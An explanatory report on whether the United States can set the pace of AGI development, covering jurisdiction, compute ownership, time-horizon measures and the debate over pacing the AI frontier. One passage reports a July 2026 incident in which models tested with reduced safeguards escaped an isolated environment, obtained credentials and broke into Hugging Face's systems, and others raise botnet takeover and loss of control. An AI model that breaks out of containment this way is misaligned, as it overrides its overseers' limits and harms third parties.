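# Does the United States control the pace of AGI development? The claim and the powers behind it

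## What the question asks and what frontier AI is made from

Whether the United States controls the pace of AGI development is a question in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions steer artificial intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Most of those companies are American, as is most of the computing power they use. The US government might therefore be able to decide how soon AGI arrives, or progress might continue elsewhere whatever it did.

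Definitions of AGI vary, and people who speak of a race may have different goals in mind. In Ostrovsky's TIME article *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (2026), the policy researcher Lennart Heim mentions deploying AI across the economy and building robots as possible goals other than human-like general intelligence. Forecasters often replace AGI with a more precisely defined milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. In November 2026 they all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", a condition that doesn't specify who could cause one.

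### How developers make and run a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, describes the process in stages. A model is a network of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between them. Developers train the network by showing it examples and adjusting the weights whenever its output is wrong. In pre-training, the longest stage, a developer runs billions or trillions of examples through tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result, partly by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. It needs less computing power but much more human labour.

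Running the finished model is called inference, and it uses chips too. Since early 2025, according to the same report, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer on each problem, and less from size alone. A rule aimed only at the largest training runs would therefore miss a growing part of what makes models better.

A developer therefore needs chips, electricity, data, algorithms, skilled people and money. The United States is strongest in chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the 2027 estimate, told Ostrovsky that compute (the chips used to train and run models) is arguably the biggest single driver of progress. Liang Wenfeng, who heads the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. The United States is weakest in electricity. China has produced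 more energy than the United States every year since 2010.

People are harder to assign to a country. China produces far more of the top researchers than the United States does, judging by who publishes at a leading conference. Many of them move to the United States, but the share working in China more than doubled between 2019 and 2022. Data and algorithms cross borders most easily, since much of the training data comes from the open internet and published methods are available to every team.

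The United States has a financial advantage for now, because few countries could keep up with the rising cost of leading AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites research estimating that the cost at the leading edge multiplies by two to three and a half each year.

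A developer can offer a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets it change the terms or cut off access at any time. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A government can order a company to switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, because every copy works without the developer's help. Even when a model is hosted, competitors can collect its answers and train their own models on them, a technique known as distillation.

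### The leading developers and their home countries

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and all three keep the weights private. Woodward and Rogoyski also count SpaceXAI's Grok among the frontier systems. Meta pioneered open-weight releases in the United States, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in such releases.

| Developer | Main models | Home country |
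|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude | United States |
| OpenAI | GPT, ChatGPT | United States |
| Google | Gemini | United States |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | United States |
| Meta | Llama, Muse | United States |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V and R series | China |
| Alibaba | Qwen | China |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | China |
| Mistral | Mistral | France |

More countries can train a capable model than this table shows. Developers in Canada, South Korea and Switzerland have all built general-purpose language models. But they don't set the pace at the frontier, and a slowdown in any one of those countries would probably go unnoticed elsewhere.

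### Three grounds of jurisdiction

A country can gain legal authority over an AI system if the company is based there, the computers are there, or the product contains that country's technology.

A government's authority over a company can affect the company's users in other countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their own governments had no part in the decision.

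A government's authority over computers depends on where they are. A data center is a large building that uses a lot of power, and the country where it stands can inspect it or shut it down, whoever owns it. The United States therefore has authority over machines on its territory even when foreign companies rent them. Location and ownership are separate, but both currently favor the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 inside the United States, and 71% of the world's total in the hands of five American companies.

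The third ground is the technology itself. US export controls, which require a government license before certain goods or know-how go abroad, also cover some products that foreign factories make with American tools, software or designs. A chip made in Taiwan can therefore fall under American rules even if it never enters the United States. This gives Washington some control over developers it has no power to give orders to. That control is weaker than under the other two grounds because it works mainly on things not yet delivered, and does not stop a chip already running in Hangzhou.

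The three grounds overlap, and other governments can use them too. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so both British and American law apply to it. An American company's data center in Malaysia is subject to Malaysian law because of its location and to American law because of its owner. When the United States moved in January 2026 to allow more sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports, according to reports that Ostrovsky cites. A model that a Chinese company trains in China on wholly Chinese chips would be outside American jurisdiction on all three grounds. How close China is to training one depends on the state of its chip industry.

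### Four claims in one

"The United States controls the pace of AGI development" bundles together four claims, any of which could be true while others are false:

1. The key resources for building AGI lie under US law.
2. Other countries' progress depends on American progress.
3. The US government has the legal power to act on those resources.
4. It would use that power.

Suppose the resources are under US law, but Chinese developers could reach AGI without American chips or models, only later. Washington could then delay AGI in America, but it could delay the world's first AGI by at most the length of the American lead. Now suppose Chinese developers depend heavily on learning from American models, but US law gives the government little say over what companies train. The world's pace would then depend on American progress, but company executives would control that progress. Even a government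 with ample legal power may prefer to go faster, perhaps because it fears China or because voters like economic growth.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Washington and Beijing can each lawfully cut other countries off from their companies' models, and that both have shown that they are willing to. The June directive supports their claim about Washington. But deciding who may use a finished model is a much smaller intervention than deciding how fast a company may build the next one, so the directive is only weak evidence that Washington could or would control the speed of development.

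The difficulty also depends on whether the government wants to speed development up, slow it down or stop it. Speeding up is the easiest, since it mostly involves giving companies things they want, such as power connections and permits. US policy can also speed up development abroad. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Ostrovsky that the January chip rule would significantly boost China's AI capabilities. Slowing down, or pacing, means development continues under some constraint, such as a cap on compute or a compulsory wait between models. A partial constraint on the leading companies may be enough. Stopping is much harder, because it fails if any capable developer carries on, and the reward for carrying on grows once everyone else has halted.

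Controlling the release of models is different from controlling development inside a company, because developers use their own models internally before, and sometimes instead of, selling them. A ban on public release would not have prevented an incident in July 2026 that Woodward and Rogoyski describe. OpenAI was testing several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. The models obtained credentials, found an unknown software flaw and got into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face.

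Internal use affects pace even more directly, because AI now does part of the research that produces better AI. The most detailed outside study of this so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and had unusual access to the company. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. If these estimates are roughly right, a government that blocked a model's release but let the company keep using it would leave much of the acceleration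 in place. It would also have trouble observing that internal use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

### How to measure pace

Judging whether a policy slows AI down requires a measure of speed. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025), proposed the best-known one, the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

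METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken by paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity who complete it successfully. METR then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. The model's chance of success is roughly 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is one half. The curve smooths over large differences between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of around that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

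The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), METR's update of 20 November 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier rate.

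A policy that halved the current pace would stretch the doubling time to 7.2 months, about what it was in the years up to 2025, when few people thought progress was slow. Ostrovsky reports an average Chinese lag of seven months, citing Epoch AI. If that lag held for time horizons, then at the current pace a Chinese model would handle tasks about a quarter as long as its American rival could.

There are good reasons not to read the horizon as a countdown to AGI. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a computer can mark, and ordinary work is messier. Human timings are also scarcer for longer tasks. In the enlarged task set that METR (2026) introduced in January, people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, and the other lengths were estimates. The November update added work that requires judgment, and the models did worse on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated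 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although newer models came closer to the standard than those of a year before.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) goes further, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. A constant gap would matter less than it seems to, because it would not affect the growth rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. Four months at one company is weak evidence against a trend that goes back to 2019. If the finding holds up, progress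 in real work is slower than a 3.6-month doubling time implies, and a government deciding whether to intervene has more time than METR's chart suggests.

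## The main answers and who holds them

Most people who write about pacing accept that American companies are ahead in AI, but they disagree about what would happen if those companies slowed down. The debate intensified in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

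### What the "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked for

The letter had 1,134 signatories on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and nearly 1,400 by mid-September (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). The signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller laboratories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. Willison (2026) also lists Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

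They asked the US government to back work with other countries on technical and institutional tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes tools for slowing AI "if it ever becomes necessary". OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms. It expects that AI may at some point speed up the development of new models so much that the world will need to pace it.

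The case for asking early is that coordination takes time to prepare. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argues that pacing will need cooperation between companies and ultimately between governments, and that without groundwork they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Verification is a large part of that groundwork, because companies and countries that distrust each other need a way to show they are keeping their promises. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, says the science of verification is nascent and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

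The signatures show that many people inside the companies, some of them very senior, want the option of slowing down. Nobody counted the people who declined to sign, so we can't tell from the signatures what most employees think. The signatories asked for an international effort because they assumed the United States could not do the job alone, an assumption that someone questioned within days.

### The case that the United States could pace AI alone

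*America First*, a Substack essay from August 2026, starts from an apparent contradiction. People often say that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down. They also say, and sometimes the same people say it, that Chinese models have improved by copying American ones. But if Chinese developers depend on American models, a slower America gives them less to copy. The argument runs roughly like this:

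1. American developers do the research that advances the frontier.
2. Chinese developers train on the outputs of public American models and quickly release open-weight models of their own.
3. Developers who depend on the leader in this way can stay close behind, but they can't take over when the leader slows down.
4. Slowing American models would therefore slow progress everywhere, without a treaty.

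This view is attractive because coordinating a handful of companies under one country's law looks much easier and faster than reaching an international agreement. Global agreements are slow and often dysfunctional, and the essayist had cited the World Trade Organization as an example the day before. A treaty with China alone would involve fewer parties but have its own problems, since Chinese leaders have already spoken publicly against "new historical injustices" in AI.

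The author calls the essay's argument speculation, "not speculation that is particularly empirically grounded", and says that the evidence of Chinese dependence consists mostly of "a few interesting tweets". One gives a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, of what lay behind the abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The author doesn't know how confident Leech would be in those numbers. The author also grants that Chinese teams invented several techniques that American laboratories now use, and that the Chinese teams trail those laboratories by only months with less compute.

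To improve on this, the author proposes measuring the proportion of any non-American release that is "downstream" of what American models can publicly do. If that proportion is high, U.S. action alone might be nearly as effective as global action, and much faster.

That statistic would be useful, but it wouldn't establish the third premise. It would measure how much Chinese developers have copied, but the argument depends on how fast they would improve if there were less to copy. A team may copy because it is easier than doing its own research, and turn to research once copying is no longer worthwhile. The techniques that Chinese teams have already contributed suggest that they could do at least some of this research. How much they could do is an empirical question, and the evidence on distillation is only partly relevant to it.

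The essay is also somewhat unclear about what would slow down. The author suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while their internal progress continued at nearly the same rate. This would deprive Chinese developers of material and preserve the American lead. It would do much less to delay AGI, which could arrive inside a company before the public saw it. Slowing internal development would delay AGI more directly, but it would also use up some of the lead. The essay's plan is therefore better suited to controlling what the rest of the world can use than to controlling when AGI arrives.

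### The case for American leadership with allies and, eventually, China

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks the United States can slow down first but cannot slow down much unless others do too. He gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is the OpenAI incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

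Amodei did not support the pause others proposed in 2023, because he saw no good use for the extra time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. He argues that researchers can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Under his proposal, companies could continue training models but would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

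His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors ongoing access close to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
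3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as they can, with serious attention to whether anyone could verify them.

Evaluators come first because the other steps require someone who can see what companies are doing. Companies need to coordinate because they face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer everyone to slow down, but each does better by carrying on, whatever its competitors do. China matters because democracies would fall behind it if they slowed down by more than their lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports this limit and quotes Amodei's reason for it. He believes a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", since Chinese projects would take the risks that American companies were avoiding and might gain military dominance even if nothing went wrong.

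Many of the industry's leaders responded favorably. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for pacing too, and said that development was "walking a narrow middle path", according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed outside evaluation. But Leicht, who wrote the Carnegie piece with Singer, points out that the companies haven't agreed on what to limit. They could limit a model's capabilities, the compute used to train it, or how they divide resources between serving current models and developing new ones. After that, someone would have to check compliance, and the government would have to turn the agreement into law so that nobody could leave it.

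#### Where the lead comes from

Anthropic had explained its view of the lead four months earlier in *2028* (2026), which describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and talent, data and better algorithms as irrelevant without enough of it. Tarun Chhabra (2025) had made the same case to a Senate committee on the company's behalf. He testified that advanced chips and the tools for making them were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap.

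Much of this technology comes from allies, so the United States can't protect its lead without them. Anthropic credits companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands as well as American ones. According to Fudan University's summary, a policy essay that Amodei published in June 2026 proposes that the United States and its allies form a coalition to share critical parts of the AI supply chain, tighten controls on chip exports and coordinate on risk. The American order that month to keep Anthropic's best models from foreigners probably did not help build such a coalition.

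According to Anthropic, Chinese developers stay close to American ones by distilling American models and by using American chips, which they smuggle in or access through data centers abroad. The company argues that if the United States and its allies closed both routes, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It illustrates the choice with two scenarios for 2028, when it expects "transformative AI systems" to have arrived.

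In the favorable scenario, Washington has tightened controls and enforced them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When American companies release a major advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for the technology. Most of the world runs on American AI, which gives Washington leverage to draw Beijing into cooperation.

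In the unfavorable scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or widened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, despite China's weak chip industry. China gains an advantage without the best model by deploying its models more quickly across its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap, adequate AI to much of the developing world.

Anthropic also thinks a narrow lead makes everyone less careful. Companies that fear being overtaken release models sooner, and governments hesitate to regulate them. A comfortable lead would let American companies slow down without much fear of losing it, so Anthropic sees protecting the lead and pacing development as complementary.

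The scenarios are illustrations, and Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them. They also support policies that would help its business, such as action against competitors who copy its models. That is a good reason to test the premises about chips and distillation against other people's evidence, though it doesn't make the reasoning wrong.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, according to his September essay, but Anthropic's *2028* puts the current American lead at "at least several months", and the average reported lag is seven months. If democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, the present lead gives them less time than Amodei wants. The rest would have to come from stricter controls, which need time to work, or from an agreement with China. The plan therefore depends on China sooner than the order of its steps suggests.

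#### What China might agree to

According to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026), Amodei says an agreement would have to be highly verifiable or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic. Anthropic believes the United States would get the best results by negotiating from a large lead. In November, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" and outlined possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

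Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States must therefore be ready to threaten throttling, and to drop the threat in exchange for a slowdown by both sides. This gives China a reason to sign that Amodei's version of a deal seems to lack. If export controls keep China behind and Washington won't negotiate over them, China has less to gain from a deal.

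Anthropic regards a large lead as leverage, but it could also make Beijing more dangerous to deal with. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

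So far, the two governments have agreed on much less than pacing. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering" within days. Singer thinks the response reflected geopolitics more than a fixed position, and may change as Chinese companies see evidence of serious danger in their own models. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Both steps would be useful preparation for governments that might later verify each other's promises, but neither commits anyone to go slower.

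The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, likewise gives the United States the leading role in its Plan A and looks to an eventual agreement with China. The blogger josefely (2026) uses game theory to reach a similar position in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, arguing that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work, so the practical task is to find verification methods that both countries could accept.

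### The case that restraint would give away the lead

The Trump administration starts with the same rivalry and draws the opposite conclusion. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, holds that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap broad economic and military benefits. The plan's main remedies are fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers and more exports of American AI to allies. The argument against slowing down has these steps:

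1. Whoever leads in AI will gain decisive economic and military advantages.
2. China wants to lead, and the United States can't reliably make it slow down or check whether it has.
3. If American companies held back, others would still build AGI, with less regard for American interests.
4. The United States should therefore keep its companies moving as fast as possible, and accept only rules that don't endanger the lead.

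Trump put it more briefly on 13 September, the day after Amodei's proposal, when he told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics, and said that winning would help to address the risks. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes his answer on safeguards. Bessent had already called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

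Vice President JD Vance also suspects the AI companies' motives. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reports that he called their campaign for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans "should not be scared". He does support some rules, however. *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026) reports that he called for Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the president's allies likewise consider the companies' warnings either overblown or self-serving. Vance could be right about the companies' motives whether or not a slowdown would work, since a company can profit from a good policy.

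Geoffrey Douglas makes a fuller case in The Patriot Post, a conservative publication. Douglas argues that tighter controls won't protect the lead, because smugglers will still move chips, Chinese companies can rent computers abroad, and China can steal the models. Pacing would also require the United States to hold back before it knows whether China will do the same. Douglas doesn't think Cold War arms control offers much guidance, because an AI system, unlike a nuclear warhead, can do both civilian and military work, and an inspector would have trouble telling the two uses apart. Leavy (2026) also sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

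Some people in the industry agree. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August that any policy delaying American releases, "even by a month", could add significant risk to American leadership. This claim seems hard to justify if China is about seven months behind, since a single one-month delay would leave most of the gap in place. The concern makes more sense if delays accumulate, or if leadership depends on which country's models businesses adopt first, since customers may not return once they have built on another model.

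People who argue that a slowdown is pointless because others would build AGI anyway usually give too little support for that conclusion. The United States could still delay by up to the length of its lead, and Amodei thinks that even a modest delay would be valuable if researchers used it well. Trump and Vance would reply that this would give up too much. They need to show that the lead is worth more than the safety work that could be done in the same months, and the claim that "whoever wins AI wins" assumes this. Anthropic, which is at least as worried about China, says that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good.

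The administration's trade policy also conflicts with its argument. If chips decide the race, selling better ones to China works against winning it. The Action Plan recommended export controls, yet the government went on to allow more chip sales. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* objected to exports of the Nvidia H20, arguing that the chip would make up for a major Chinese shortage. People who want the United States to win the race disagree about such sales. Those in favor often hope to keep China dependent on American technology, but Anthropic replied that exports would not divert Beijing from pursuing self-reliance.

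Public opinion is another obstacle for them. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC that josefely quotes, 64% of Americans, including majorities in both main parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8% thought it was too slow. The poll does not show how people would feel if a slowdown meant falling behind China, which is the trade-off Trump presents.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop AI from spreading, much as Douglas does when he points to smuggling and theft. But they think the United States can regulate AI well at home without losing its lead. If they are right, Washington could regulate its own companies for the benefit of Americans without first solving the problem of China, though this would not give it control over the world's pace. The White House also doubts how much the United States can hold back, but its position is quite different.

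### The case that "who controls the race" is the wrong question

Several critics think the argument gives too much attention to countries. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that the development of any new technology "bends toward money". A few lightly regulated companies are competing for market share and investors, and that competition drives their speed. On this account, rivalry between Washington and Beijing poorly explains why a company releases its next model in March instead of June. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei proposed to slow it. The company was preparing to go public, claimed a potential market of $30 trillion and had two consecutive profitable quarters.

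Karpf's argument is about who sets the pace now, and it doesn't rule out the government taking over. He says that regulation shapes incentives and that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable. The companies may need the government's help even to slow down, since executives may control the speed of their own companies but not that of the industry. Leicht notes that one major developer outside an agreement to slow down could leave almost as much risk as before, and that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop companies from coordinating.

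Other critics doubt that China is racing the United States to AGI. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, argued in April 2026 testimony that China is not aiming at AGI. Anthropic's own account offers some support for this view. Beijing's "AI+" program prioritizes using AI across the economy and the state, and its interest in "embodied intelligence" suggests a focus on robots and other machines. If deploying AI in these ways is China's main goal, an American slowdown would be less likely to let China reach AGI first, and the American government would have more control over AGI than most people assume.

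But companies do not necessarily share their government's priorities. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-funded, talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced AI. A country could also reach AGI without making it a goal, by closely following one that did. And Beijing could change its mind, perhaps because an American breakthrough convinced it that AGI was close. Chan's argument is therefore more reassuring about a brief slowdown than about a long one.

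A third group objects to describing AI development as a race, which the Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real* calls misleading. Bauschard asks what a country is supposed to lead in. An American model might be the best at solving mathematical problems while Chinese AI runs in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one country can do to another, for example if China could attack American weapons systems with software that American defenses couldn't detect. A higher place on a general ranking doesn't show that a country has gained such an ability. Turning a good model into military power also takes factories, energy, minerals, engineers and organization.

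Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's reasoning. Amodei warns that AI might escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If AI is likely to be uncontrollable, winning is worth less, because the winner may not control it either. Amodei could answer that both dangers are real and that either is enough to justify caution. That seems fair, but it means that a lead is valuable only if the leader can control what it has built.

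In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri criticizes a policy encouraged by the view that AI is a race. Under this policy, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", governments give up safety rules in the hope that AI dominance will make them secure. He argues that because capabilities spread within months, a country that does this gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage, and its rivals feel pressure to do the same. His argument would be weaker if tighter controls could produce the two-year lead that Anthropic hopes for, since the advantage would then last longer.

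None of this shows that the United States could safely ignore China. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop development while China continues. The critics' more useful contribution is to make their opponents specify which capability they mean, how large a gap would matter and for how long.

### The facts in dispute

Five factual questions divide these positions, and a person could reasonably give different answers to each.

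| Question | Would favor American control of the pace | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls compute? | China can't get enough advanced chips without American or allied technology | Smuggling, overseas rental and Chinese factories supply enough |
| How much do followers depend on American models? | Most of their progress comes from copying | Their own research could sustain a similar speed |
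| What happens if the United States slows down alone? | Followers slow down too, or stay behind until the slowdown ends | A Chinese company draws level and carries on |
| What can the government legally order? | It can limit training and internal use | It can limit little beyond exports and sales |
| Who decides in practice? | Officials would use their powers and companies would comply | Executives and investors set the speed, or officials prefer to go faster |

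Whether China has enough compute and whether it depends on American models are separate questions, and they could have opposite answers. If China made enough chips but still relied on American models for ideas, export controls would achieve little and holding back models might achieve a lot. If Chinese researchers were short of chips but needed no help with ideas, the reverse would be true. *America First* bases its argument on China's dependence on American models. Anthropic bases its argument mainly on chips, and treats distillation as a gap in the controls that Washington should close.

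The answer about slowing alone depends partly on the answers to both, and on how long the slowdown lasts. Chinese developers might fall further behind during a short American pause because they would have no new American models to learn from, but they might still catch up during a long one. Legal power matters most to people who want to slow development itself, because a government that can only restrict exports has fewer ways to limit what a company trains for its own use.

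Even if Amodei and the administration agreed on all these facts, they would still judge the risks differently. Amodei writes that he agrees with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. He differs from the administration mainly over how dangerous it is for American companies to continue at their present speed.

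## Who controls the chips and the computing power

Control of compute is the easiest of the disputed facts to measure, because chips are physical goods and the companies that sell them publish accounts. Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They involve a lot of guesswork about who bought which chips, so small differences between them mean little.

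### Who owns the world's AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is a database of which companies hold the leading AI chips. Epoch's researchers use company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei have delivered, and then divide them among the buyers. They convert the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second with an Nvidia H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Where the inputs are uncertain, they run the calculation many times with different values and report the median.

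The 71% share held by five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) comes from this method. Epoch AI gives that figure for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts Google alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total. All Chinese companies together had just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners, and China's share had fallen over time.

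OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies rather than owning the chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably more than 1 million. The five best-equipped developers, which also include xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta, together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute.

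Control is easier in one way because a government could restrict OpenAI or Anthropic through the few American companies that rent them computing power. But a limit on only the five leading developers would leave more than half of the world's AI compute available to everyone else. American companies also own much of that compute, so Washington would have to regulate cloud providers as well as the leading developers.

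#### Why other counts give different shares

The ownership count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world total, which would raise China's share to 8 or 9%. The top of Epoch AI's range would raise it to about 13%.

Counting by location also changes the result. The 72% share for the United States comes from a count by location based on customs records, which puts China's share at about 10%, including chips that China made itself. This count may include some smuggled machines. Epoch AI points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

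The American figures of 71% and 72% are close partly by coincidence. The 71% figure covers five companies' machines anywhere in the world, while the 72% figure covers all machines in the United States, regardless of who owns them.

Some counts put the American share closer to 75%. Counts that include only computing clusters researchers can verify tend to overstate the American share, because China discloses little about its clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses such data and treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound.

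Comparing countries by the electricity their data centers use gives another result, because newer chips do more work per watt. A country with older chips has a larger share of the electricity use than of the computing power. OpenAI's data center capacity roughly tripled in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, but its computing power grew about fourfold. Analysts can also confuse the electricity that chips draw with what the whole data center draws, which is roughly twice as much.

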